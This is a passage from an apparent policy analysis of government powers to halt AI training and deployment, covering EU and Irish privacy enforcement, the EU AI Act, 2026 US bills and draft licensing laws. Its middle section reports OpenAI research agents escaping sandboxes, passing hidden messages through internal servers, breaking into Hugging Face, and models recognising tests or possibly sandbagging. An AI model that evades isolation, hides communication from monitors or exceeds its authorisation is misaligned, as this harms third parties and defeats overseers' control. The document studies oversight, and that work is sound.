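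The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) calls its ban on DeepSeek "definitive", although the investigation was still under way. The ban has no expiry date and no list of conditions for lifting it. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek was able to respond in writing first, but it used its only response to deny that the law applied. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. It cannot stop people from using copies of DeepSeek's openly published models that they have already downloaded.

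Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for many American technology companies, has relied more on courts and negotiation. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month. Meta had already paused its European training plans in June 2024 after talks with the commission. It resumed them in May 2025 with clearer notices and easier ways to object.

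The commission was still working this way in late 2026. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) reports that, at the commission's request, X stopped training on information about other people that its Grok Bot agent had gathered. On 4 December the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents could read. The commission says it will take further action if necessary to enforce these promises. The threat of an order is evidently much of the reason companies comply, but the public learns little about the evidence or how close the commission came to issuing one.

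### Why privacy law is quick and why it fits catastrophe badly

The Garante and the ANPD could act under existing data protection law, without waiting for an AI law. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and nearly every large language model has learned from some personal data. A missing privacy notice is already a violation, so officials did not have to predict a disaster. The company usually knows how to fix a missing notice, so officials can specify exactly what will end the order, as a mine inspector can when a roof is weak.

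The same features make privacy law a poor tool against catastrophic danger. Like California's S.B. 53, it lets officials act only against a violation, and the developer of a very dangerous model may not have committed one. Yet officials could force a harmless chatbot offline within a day because of an inadequate privacy notice.

An authority worried about a dangerous model might look for a privacy violation as a pretext to halt it, and it would often find one. But the company could then end the order by correcting the violation, and the model would be back within weeks. A national order also has limited geographic reach. Italy's order protected the data of people in Italy, but an attacker could have used ChatGPT from almost anywhere else to harm Italians.

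### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the danger of models directly. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request three kinds of measures from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with the act's basic duties, such as documentation. It can ask for steps to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to disable or take back what customers already have.

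Oddly, the act sets an evidentiary threshold for measures to reduce a risk but none specifically for taking the model off the market, which must only be "necessary and appropriate". Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as powers for serious cases. That reading is sensible because EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, but the act's wording leaves the Commission considerable discretion.

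The provider normally has a right to be heard first. Article 94 of the act applies the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts. The authority can skip this step if health, safety or another protected public interest makes the matter too urgent to wait. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Commission could therefore act before a hearing, but it would have to justify doing so.

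Although the Commission's measure is called a "request", a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission must let the provider comment again before imposing the fine, so a determined company could keep its model available for some time. An Italian company that defied the Garante's order would have faced criminal penalties as well.

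National authorities supervise AI systems, the products built on models. If they have good reason to think a system is risky, they must evaluate it under Article 79. If the system breaks the act's rules, they can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, they can provisionally ban or restrict the system in their own country. Article 82 extends some of this power to high-risk systems that comply with the act but are still dangerous. The Commission's AI Office instead supervises products such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the system.

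The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply wherever the provider is based, and a company can be fined just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission says its AI Office will try "technical compliance dialogues" first and use its formal powers if those fail. No request to withdraw or recall a model appears to have become public since the powers took effect. In May, the Parliament and the member states' governments had agreed to change other parts of the AI Act, mainly for industrial AI and products that already have their own safety rules, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026).

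Restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to supplying a model to other people. The Commission might try to limit a developer's internal use of a model by requesting that the developer reduce systemic risk, but that would push the act beyond the products on the European market it was written for. Using the act against an unfinished training run in the United States would be harder still.

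## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and what evidence could stop a training run

To stop an unfinished model in time, officials would need evidence about it, and most of that evidence exists only inside the company. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show that a developer's staff can see much of this evidence before anyone outside does, and that they can easily misjudge it.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

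In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and for many tasks OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round both barriers. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Two weeks later an agent used the same server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May.

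A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced it to agents using a server as a message board, but the staff on duty decided the test under way did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the server. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI resumed its tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled that outage did not know about the message board.

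The tests measured whether models could find and exploit software flaws, so OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. By 8 July agents stuck on these 198 tasks had set up a new message board, and they began looking for answers on other companies' systems. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

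Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had told Hugging Face whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI staff began stopping the tests that day and connected them to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

There was no obvious point at which a government halt order would have helped. On 16 July officials could have known about the attack, but not which company to stop. By the time OpenAI came forward, it had already begun stopping the tests itself. On 27 June the breach was still two weeks away, which left time for an order and even a short hearing beforehand. But only OpenAI had the alert, and an official who saw it would have learned that agents were misusing an internal server, which the company's own staff did not consider a reason to stop.

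### The company's own pauses

After the breach, OpenAI halted much of its own research. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had first stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

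On 20 September another research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided not to resume training the escaped model and planned a new run instead.

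OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's new safeguards. OpenAI can now cut off a research model within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The system that does this also stops model output if it breaks down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. A government order could therefore take effect at OpenAI almost as soon as it reached the right person.

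But the 35 seconds cover only the time after the instruction. In September it took 18 minutes for the monitoring system to raise an alert and a person to acknowledge it, and in the summer nearly eight weeks passed between the first sightings and the decision to stop the tests. Faster switches do little to shorten such delays.

The September escape is not known to have harmed anyone, yet OpenAI stopped its most important research for 11 days. The company could be that cautious because it did not have to justify the pause to a judge. A government that ordered the same pause would have to explain why one security gap required stopping every advanced model at the company.

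### Whether a model in training can hurt anyone

A developer could object that an unfinished model is a file of numbers that harms nobody until somebody uses it, so officials could forbid its use instead of stopping the training.

This is largely right about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge fixed collection and takes no actions. In reinforcement learning with tools, however, the model runs code, opens files and sends requests to other computers, so training is already a form of use. The first unauthorised message in May and the September escape both happened during training runs.

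The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so an order that stopped only training would not have prevented it. An order that stopped all testing would deprive officials of the tests they need to find out whether the danger has passed. They could allow tests on machines with no outside connection.

A thief can also copy a checkpoint before release, and a model that staff use internally may have access to the company's own systems. According to Axios, the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI in July and gained administrator control over part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for grading dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, the highest level, even if the company has no plans to release it.

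All these harms depend on what the model can reach, though, so officials should first consider cutting off its access. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break through the barriers. An official could justify ordering these measures on much weaker evidence than a full halt would need, because the company could continue training.

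Isolation can fail, as it did in July and September, when OpenAI had not given the models internet access. The case for halting the run itself is strongest when a model has just escaped and nobody yet knows how, or when it keeps finding new ways out, as OpenAI's agents did in July within days of the server being rebuilt.

### Six kinds of evidence

A regulator considering whether to halt an unreleased model might have any of the evidence in this table. The times are rough estimates of how long a competent team with access to the company's records would need to check each item.

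| Evidence | How it arises | Time to check | What it shows by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real incident | A victim, a monitor or an outside researcher notices an attack | Hours to confirm the attack, days to trace it to a model | Imminent danger, if the model is still running |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Testers give the model tasks such as breaking into a practice system | Days to weeks | Capability |
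| Signs of deception or sabotage | Monitoring software flags the model's reasoning or actions | Minutes to hours for one alert, weeks for a pattern | A tendency to misbehave, and sometimes an attack in progress |
| Stolen weights | Security logs or an intelligence agency point to a theft | Days to months | Imminent danger, if the model is already capable |
| A whistleblower's report | An employee contacts officials | Hours with documents, possibly months without | Whatever the employee saw |
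| A forecast from scaling | Researchers extrapolate from smaller models or earlier checkpoints | Until the training is nearly finished | A possible future capability |

A real incident is usually good evidence that a model can do harm, but officials may blame the wrong model or company. TechSpot describes a report by the research group Transluce that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that its website was affected. Evidence from an incident also goes out of date. After the July breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the breach no longer showed that anyone needed to stop the model, although it still proved that the model had been dangerous.

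Capability tests can take longer to interpret than officials might expect. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. The company's experts had needed more than three weeks, and outsiders would probably not have been faster. OpenAI still prepared Astra for release, with stronger safeguards, because it did not treat a dangerous capability as proof that the released product would be dangerous.

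Such tests can exaggerate the danger because testers often remove safeguards to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI later repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Tests can also miss a danger. The agents behind the July incident used an exceptionally large amount of computing power, so a regulator with a smaller budget might have run the same tests and seen nothing alarming.

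Monitoring often gives the earliest warning, but it also produces false alarms. If software checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff will have ten false alarms to investigate every day. Some of the July alarms would have been easy to interpret, because agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. Some then did it anyway, while others refused to take part. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning, but it had improved them using hindsight from the incident, so a monitor built before July might have done worse.

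Officials should also be careful about inferring a motive from such signs. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the July agent if the word means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the agent had malicious goals of its own. The motive hardly matters for an immediate halt, since Hugging Face's servers were compromised either way. It matters more when officials decide whether the company has fixed the cause.

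Evidence of stolen weights is often weaker than it first appears, because a log may show only that an intruder could have copied a file. Even if the theft is certain, halting training cannot recover the weights. It can only prevent the thief from stealing a better checkpoint later, and an order to disconnect and secure the servers would do that without ending the run.

A whistleblower can tell officials what managers overlooked, such as the sightings in late May. But an employee usually sees only part of a project and may misunderstand it or hold a grudge against the company. Even so, developers take such warnings seriously. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A regulator would want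 to see the test results and messages behind such a warning before relying on it.

Forecasts are the weakest grounds for acting without a hearing. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add computing power, but it is much harder to predict when the model will manage a particular task. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps in a row, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 80%, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. At 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 97% it succeeds 54% of the time. A small error in forecasting the success rate per step can therefore cause a large error in forecasting whether the attack will succeed. Officials can test new checkpoints as the run proceeds, which usually leaves time to hear the company.

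The different kinds of evidence make a stronger case together. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could attack somebody, and an alert may show that it has started breaking rules. If the same model also has a way onto the internet, officials have a good argument that the danger is imminent. By early July, OpenAI's staff had seen enough evidence to make that argument, but it was spread across different teams.

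### When a model recognises the test

Alignment evaluations test how a model behaves rather than what it can do. For example, testers may give it a chance to break a rule when nobody seems to be watching. The result is useful only if the model would behave the same way in real use.

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. This suspicion doesn't necessarily change how a model acts, and it might also arise during ordinary work. But if a model that suspects a test behaves well, testers can't tell whether it would behave the same way without the suspicion.

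When a model recognises a test, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones, because a model could hide an ability to break into computers by deliberately failing but cannot fake one. Knowing about a test also does not always improve a model's behaviour. Some of OpenAI's agents had read online how the hacking test's creators scored it, and concluded that the right answer was not enough. They kept attacking Hugging Face for further proof, in many cases days after finding the answer, although OpenAI's version of the test did not check for that proof.

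A halt is easier to start than to end, because officials can stop a model after it does something alarming, but before letting it resume they need to know that it won't do so again. A model that recognises tests might pass them without having changed. Anthropic's new filter for Fable was easier to check, since testers could see whether it blocked Amazon's jailbreak.

Records of a model's real work can help show whether new safeguards are effective. In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model that had misbehaved during staff use in ways its earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added monitoring and replayed a small set of the tasks where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. A regulator could ask for a similar replay before lifting an order, but only if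 staff had already used the model and left such records.

### Relying on the company's own reports

Nearly all this evidence would reach the government through the developer, unless an outsider notices an attack or an employee speaks up. Disclosing it can hurt the developer. The July breach led to the AI Kill Switch Act and a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states seeking answers. That announcement's claim that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July shows how little outsiders knew.

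California's attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. The state claims that the company had disclosed only 28 of these incidents, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026). The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even subpoenas did not give a large state the facts it would need for an emergency order.

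Other delays have come to light without a lawsuit. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes how an agent turned a wiki page into another message board. An OpenAI agent also got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the Australian authorities learned of it only in September.

A power to halt training based on such reports could make companies more secretive. A report could set the developer's research back by weeks, while staying silent might have no consequences if nobody else noticed the problem. The company might also monitor its models less, so that it found fewer problems to report. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning was not running during the July tests. After the Fable order, Ben Murphy worried that developers would tell the government less, and this concern applies even more strongly to unreleased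 models because outsiders see so little of them.

The effect would vary with the kind of evidence. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did, so OpenAI would have risked exposure by staying silent. When a test result is worrying or an alert goes off but no harm follows, there is no victim to report it. Companies can hide this kind of evidence most easily, but it is also the most likely to arrive early enough for a halt to help.

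American aviation deals with a similar problem by separating reports from punishment. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can report it to a programme run by NASA, which removes names before sharing what it learns. If the pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence for that violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could waive fines in the same way, but it could not rule out halting a model that a company had reported as dangerous. It could instead require officials to count prompt reporting in the company's favour when choosing between a full halt and a milder order.

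The government could also accept a company's own pause in place of an order. Unlike AMVAC's promise about Dacthal, a written agreement with penalties for resuming early would be enforceable, and it would give the developer less reason to fear reporting than an order would. But penalties for concealment would have to be larger than the maximum under California's S.B. 53, which is small compared with the cost of stopping a frontier training run.

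Independent access would reduce the government's reliance on the company's honesty. After the July breach, OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. Outsiders with continuous access of this kind could see alerts before an incident. Whistleblower protections would help when managers kept important records from those outsiders.

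OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI eventually wants full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A law requiring developers to file this documentation with a regulator would come close to requiring a licence to train. Developers would have to supply evidence about every run, including the ones that seemed to be going well. The regulator could then justify a pause by showing that a file was missing or inadequate, without proving that disaster was near.

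## The Center for AI Policy's model legislation and earlier licensing designs

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation in Washington, drafted a law that would have required developers of the most capable models to hold such a licence. The draft was model legislation, a complete bill that an outside group writes in the hope that a member of Congress will introduce it. It also contained emergency powers, which the center's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presented as a way to address "imminent AI threats". A second version followed in 2025. Neither version has become law, but both show how an emergency halt might work when a regulator already supervises the developer.

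### What the 2024 draft would have allowed

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have created a new agency under an administrator whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause commentary on the draft, explains that the President could declare an emergency because of an AI-related risk to national security. The declaration could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could:

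- suspend permits;
- stop activities related to frontier AI;
- require safety precautions;
- seize model weights;
- limit access to hardware;
- impose a general moratorium.

A final clause would have let the administrator take any other action that fitted the law's scheme and seemed necessary to protect against "an imminent major security risk". Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, writes in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that officials could also seize or destroy hardware and software, post guards at data centres, and call on the FBI and federal marshals. Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps within their power to comply would have committed a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

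The moratorium is the most unusual item. EPA's emergency order named one weedkiller, and a mine inspector's order covers only the area the danger reaches. A moratorium would also stop developers whose models nobody suspected. A later hearing would do little for such a developer, because proving its own model safe would not rebut the President's finding about AI in general.

The draft also gave the administrator a less conspicuous way to stop training, through rulemaking. A major new federal rule normally waits 60 days so that Congress can review it. The administrator could skip the wait by finding that the delay would leave a major security risk uncontained, although Congress could still vote the rule down. If the rule made a definition or a scoring criterion stricter, a court could weaken it or set it aside only on clear and convincing evidence that the administrator had exceeded the agency's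 authority or that relaxing the rule would pose no major security risk.

That clause reversed the usual burden of proof. The administrator could in effect halt a class of training runs, without declaring an emergency, by lowering the threshold at which a model needed a permit. A developer that challenged this in court would then have to prove that there was no catastrophic risk, and to a higher standard than most civil lawsuits require.

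### Two months or six

Chilson wrote that the administrator could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months without the President's approval. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, accused him of exaggerating the period and said the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. As the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe knew the draft well and had the most reason to defend it. Neither man quoted the clause that set the period.

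They also disagreed about weather forecasting models. Chilson said the new agency would govern them, and Green-Lowe said the draft explicitly exempted them. Mowshowitz describes a fast-track application of less than two pages for such systems, which is closer to Green-Lowe's version but still requires developers to apply.

Even two months is a long time for one official to keep an industry closed. It is more than three times as long as Fable was offline, and the Senate's rejected 1970 plan for factories would have allowed only 72 hours. Requiring presidential approval at the end of the two months is also a weak check, because the President appoints the administrator. Approval would show that the White House supported the halt, but not that anyone independent had examined the evidence.

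Mowshowitz was less sure about the emergency powers than about most of the draft, but he could not think of a better alternative. He asked critics what they would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat to the country, and argued that a president would stop it with or without a statute. Two years later, officials acted much as he had expected, using export law to get Fable offline. The sponsors of a Senate bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023–24) had said the government might lack the authority to respond adequately to extreme risks from frontier models.

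Mowshowitz conceded that a government may invent emergencies to use its emergency powers, and he named elections as the check on this. But an election might be years away, and voters are unlikely to decide it on whether officials treated one AI company fairly. His argument also supports a power to stop one dangerous system much better than it supports a year-long moratorium, because a president facing an attack by one model needs to stop that model and perhaps others like it.

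Jules Robins, who read the draft at Mowshowitz's request, worried more that officials would do too little. Robins welcomed a provision that gave a second person in the agency legal standing to contest its head's decisions as not cautious enough. This is a more practical answer to regulatory capture than the workplace safety law's, which relies on endangered workers to sue, because an official inside the agency would already have access to test results that outsiders lack. Robins feared, however, that confidentiality rules would get in the way.

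### What changed in 2025

The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced its second draft, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025. The main differences are these:

| | 2024 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Duties began at 10²⁴ computing operations in the final training run, with stricter tiers above | Only developers of general-purpose systems who spend at least $1 billion on training |
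| Permits | Separate ones for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment | Deployment permits, plus security standards for data centres |
| Who examines the model | Panels of three judges inside the agency, with private technical evaluators to help | Independent auditors, whose work the agency reviews |
| Emergency powers | A presidential declaration and a long list of measures | Procedures for government intervention, with compensation for innocent parties |

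The financial floor exempted most developers from the law. A modern AI chip performs roughly 500 trillion useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁴ operations take about 550,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that costs $1 million to $2 million. The new financial floor is several hundred times higher, although the two thresholds measure slightly different things.

A high floor makes sense for permits because it spares small companies the paperwork, but it makes less sense for an emergency power. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights, or retrains a published model to attack computers, may spend very little. If the emergency power had the same floor, officials could not use it against that person.

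The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) acknowledged that the second draft was ambitious by the standards of Congress at the time, but described it as close to the minimum that would protect humanity from risks that could kill millions of people.

The most interesting addition is compensation for innocent parties, and its effect depends on who counts as innocent. The easiest case is a bystander, such as a data centre owner that loses the use of its chips because a tenant trained something dangerous on them. A customer whose product stopped working has a similar claim, but there may be millions of such customers. The hardest case is a developer that followed every rule and lost a month because officials misread a test.

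Paying that developer would reduce its reasons to hide bad results, especially if the law treated prompt reporting as a sign of innocence. Compensation would also encourage officials to keep orders narrow, since halting one tool would cost the government less than halting a whole model. But officials worried about the cost might hesitate during a real attack. Congress could reduce that danger by paying from a separate fund instead of the agency's budget. Without a compensation statute, a developer would have to rely on the general law on government takings of property, which has rarely helped the targets of emergency orders.

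### The Gladstone plan, academic proposals and a treaty

In March 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI published a 284-page action plan on AI risks, commissioned by the State Department. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center for AI Policy presented its first draft as corresponding to the plan's fourth "line of effort", which concerns putting safeguards into law. The Center said it did not agree with every suggestion in the plan, so the details of the emergency clause are best read as the Center's own.

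Earlier academic proposals were less specific. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, suggested licences for frontier models and enforcement powers for a supervisory authority. "Enforcement powers" could mean anything from a fine to an immediate shutdown, and the paper's summary does not specifically mention a power to act before a hearing. The newsletter From the New World attacked the paper as a case for authoritarian control.

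The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed giving government or accredited private auditors the power to prohibit the release of an advanced system with a significant unresolved risk. Auditors can keep a dangerous model off the market only if the danger is apparent before release, and testers can miss a flaw, as they did with Fable. A licensing law therefore also needs rules for what happens after approval, including an emergency power.

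*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the different premise that superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task, is likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. This is the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work. Their draft treaty would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the Center's 2024 draft began to require monthly tests. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

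Under such a ban, officials who want to stop a training run only have to show how much computing it uses, which is largely a matter of counting chips and hours. They need no evidence that the particular model is dangerous. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities, so an inspector who found 10,000 unregistered chips would not have to understand what anyone was training on them. At 500 trillion operations a second each, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

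Because the treaty's rule is simple, it would stop a harmless large model as readily as a dangerous one. Better algorithms can also make a small training run more dangerous than an older large one, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms too. They would lift the limits only after conditions such as years of proven success in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Their proposal makes sense if large training runs are so dangerous that governments should stop them all for perhaps decades. A government that wants most runs to continue needs some way to identify the dangerous ones. The researchers see no political will for the treaty yet.

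### Why permits make an emergency order easier to write

An official who wants to halt an unlicensed developer may first have to find out where the model runs, who can turn it off and what it can do. Under the Center's 2024 draft, officials would already have much of this information on file. Even a developer in the second-lowest tier would have to register its training run's purpose, maximum computing power and location, including any cloud services, and test the model every month.

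The draft required a developer to stop training and report to the agency, without waiting for an order, if a model in that tier reached 80% on any of certain benchmarks, because the model then belonged in the tier that needed a permit. The developer would know this rule before starting, so it would have much less reason to complain of surprise.

For the more capable models, an applicant's score depended partly on its forecast of what the model would be able to do, and on its plan for responding if the forecast proved wrong. The plan could include a full halt in training. An applicant for deployment also had to explain how it would monitor the system and shut it down if necessary.

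Suppose a developer's file contains a forecast that its finished model will solve no more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Halfway through the run, the model solves 45%. The official can order the developer to carry out its own halt plan, using two numbers the developer supplied as evidence. The law could make this gap grounds for a halt, so officials would not have to prove that the finished model would be dangerous. The later hearing would also be manageable, since the developer would have to explain why its forecast was so far off and produce a better one.

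The gap shows that the developer understands the model less well than it claimed, but does not prove that the model is dangerous. It is a good reason to pause and investigate, but a poor reason for a long shutdown. Developers would also learn to protect themselves with high forecasts. A company that predicted 60% would never set off the alarm, so the agency would have to question implausibly high forecasts before the run began.

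A developer with a permit would still have the right to a prompt hearing, as the case of John Barchi's harness-racing licence shows. But a licensing law can require the developer to prove that its product is safe, as pesticide law does, and can state in advance what would justify a suspension and what would end it.

The permit system that provides this clarity would burden all developers, including those whose models never cause an emergency. The 2024 draft required a new permit for each substantial change to a model and gave the judges 60 days to decide. A developer that substantially changed its model every two months would therefore nearly always have an application pending. The agency could also consider an applicant's reputation, and Mowshowitz feared that officials would use this discretion to keep out newcomers or people they disliked. An official who wants to block a company for political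 reasons would find it easier to defend delaying or denying a permit than issuing an emergency order, because a permit decision requires no claim of imminent danger.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers already face something like a licensing system, but without the published criteria and appeals that a statute could provide.

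Publishing good criteria may be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation depend on evaluation and audit methods that do not yet exist. A permit based on a poor test could make an emergency order harder to defend, because the developer would point out that the government had recently approved the model.

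Permits also do nothing about a developer that never applies. The Center's 2024 draft made it a felony to train a model after the agency had refused a permit, but a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year, to use or improve a frontier model without a permit. A developer that expected a refusal would therefore risk a lighter penalty by not applying, and the agency would not know about the model it might most need to stop. The draft's register of high-performance chips might have revealed such a developer, but only if the chips had been sold legally.

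Congress could get much of the same information without requiring developers to get permission to train. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give licensed private verifiers access to their records at any time, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

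## The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the secretary issue an emergency halt order with or without such a referral. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. On the same day Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Officials could use the FRONTIER Act against a danger that has not yet caused any trouble, but under the AI Kill Switch Act they would have to wait until something had gone wrong.

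### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", a term the bill defines in two steps. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in that incident:

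- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must therefore be near, but the disaster itself could be years away. Under pesticide and mine law, the harm itself must be near. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that might help somebody release a virus in two years arguably presents a risk today. A judge might still apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", though judges usually follow a statute's own definition. The bill also does not state how likely the disaster must be, beyond the word "material".

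The definition excludes lawful federal government activity. It also excludes information that people can find in much the same form outside AI models. This would not have helped Anthropic much over Fable, because Anthropic's main evidence was that other companies' models could write the same exploit. Anthropic could instead have argued that the weapons item on the list did not apply, because help from a rival's public model is "publicly available". The bill does not settle whether officials may halt one model for a danger that several models share.

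The power covers any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Renting the chips for such a run would cost roughly $110 million to $170 million. The power has no minimum revenue requirement, so it would cover a start-up with one large model and no customers. It would not cover a thief who only runs stolen weights, because the thief has not trained anything and is not working with the developer.

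### The provisional order

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, not a technical assessment. The secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the secretary appoints, but does not need the under secretary's agreement.

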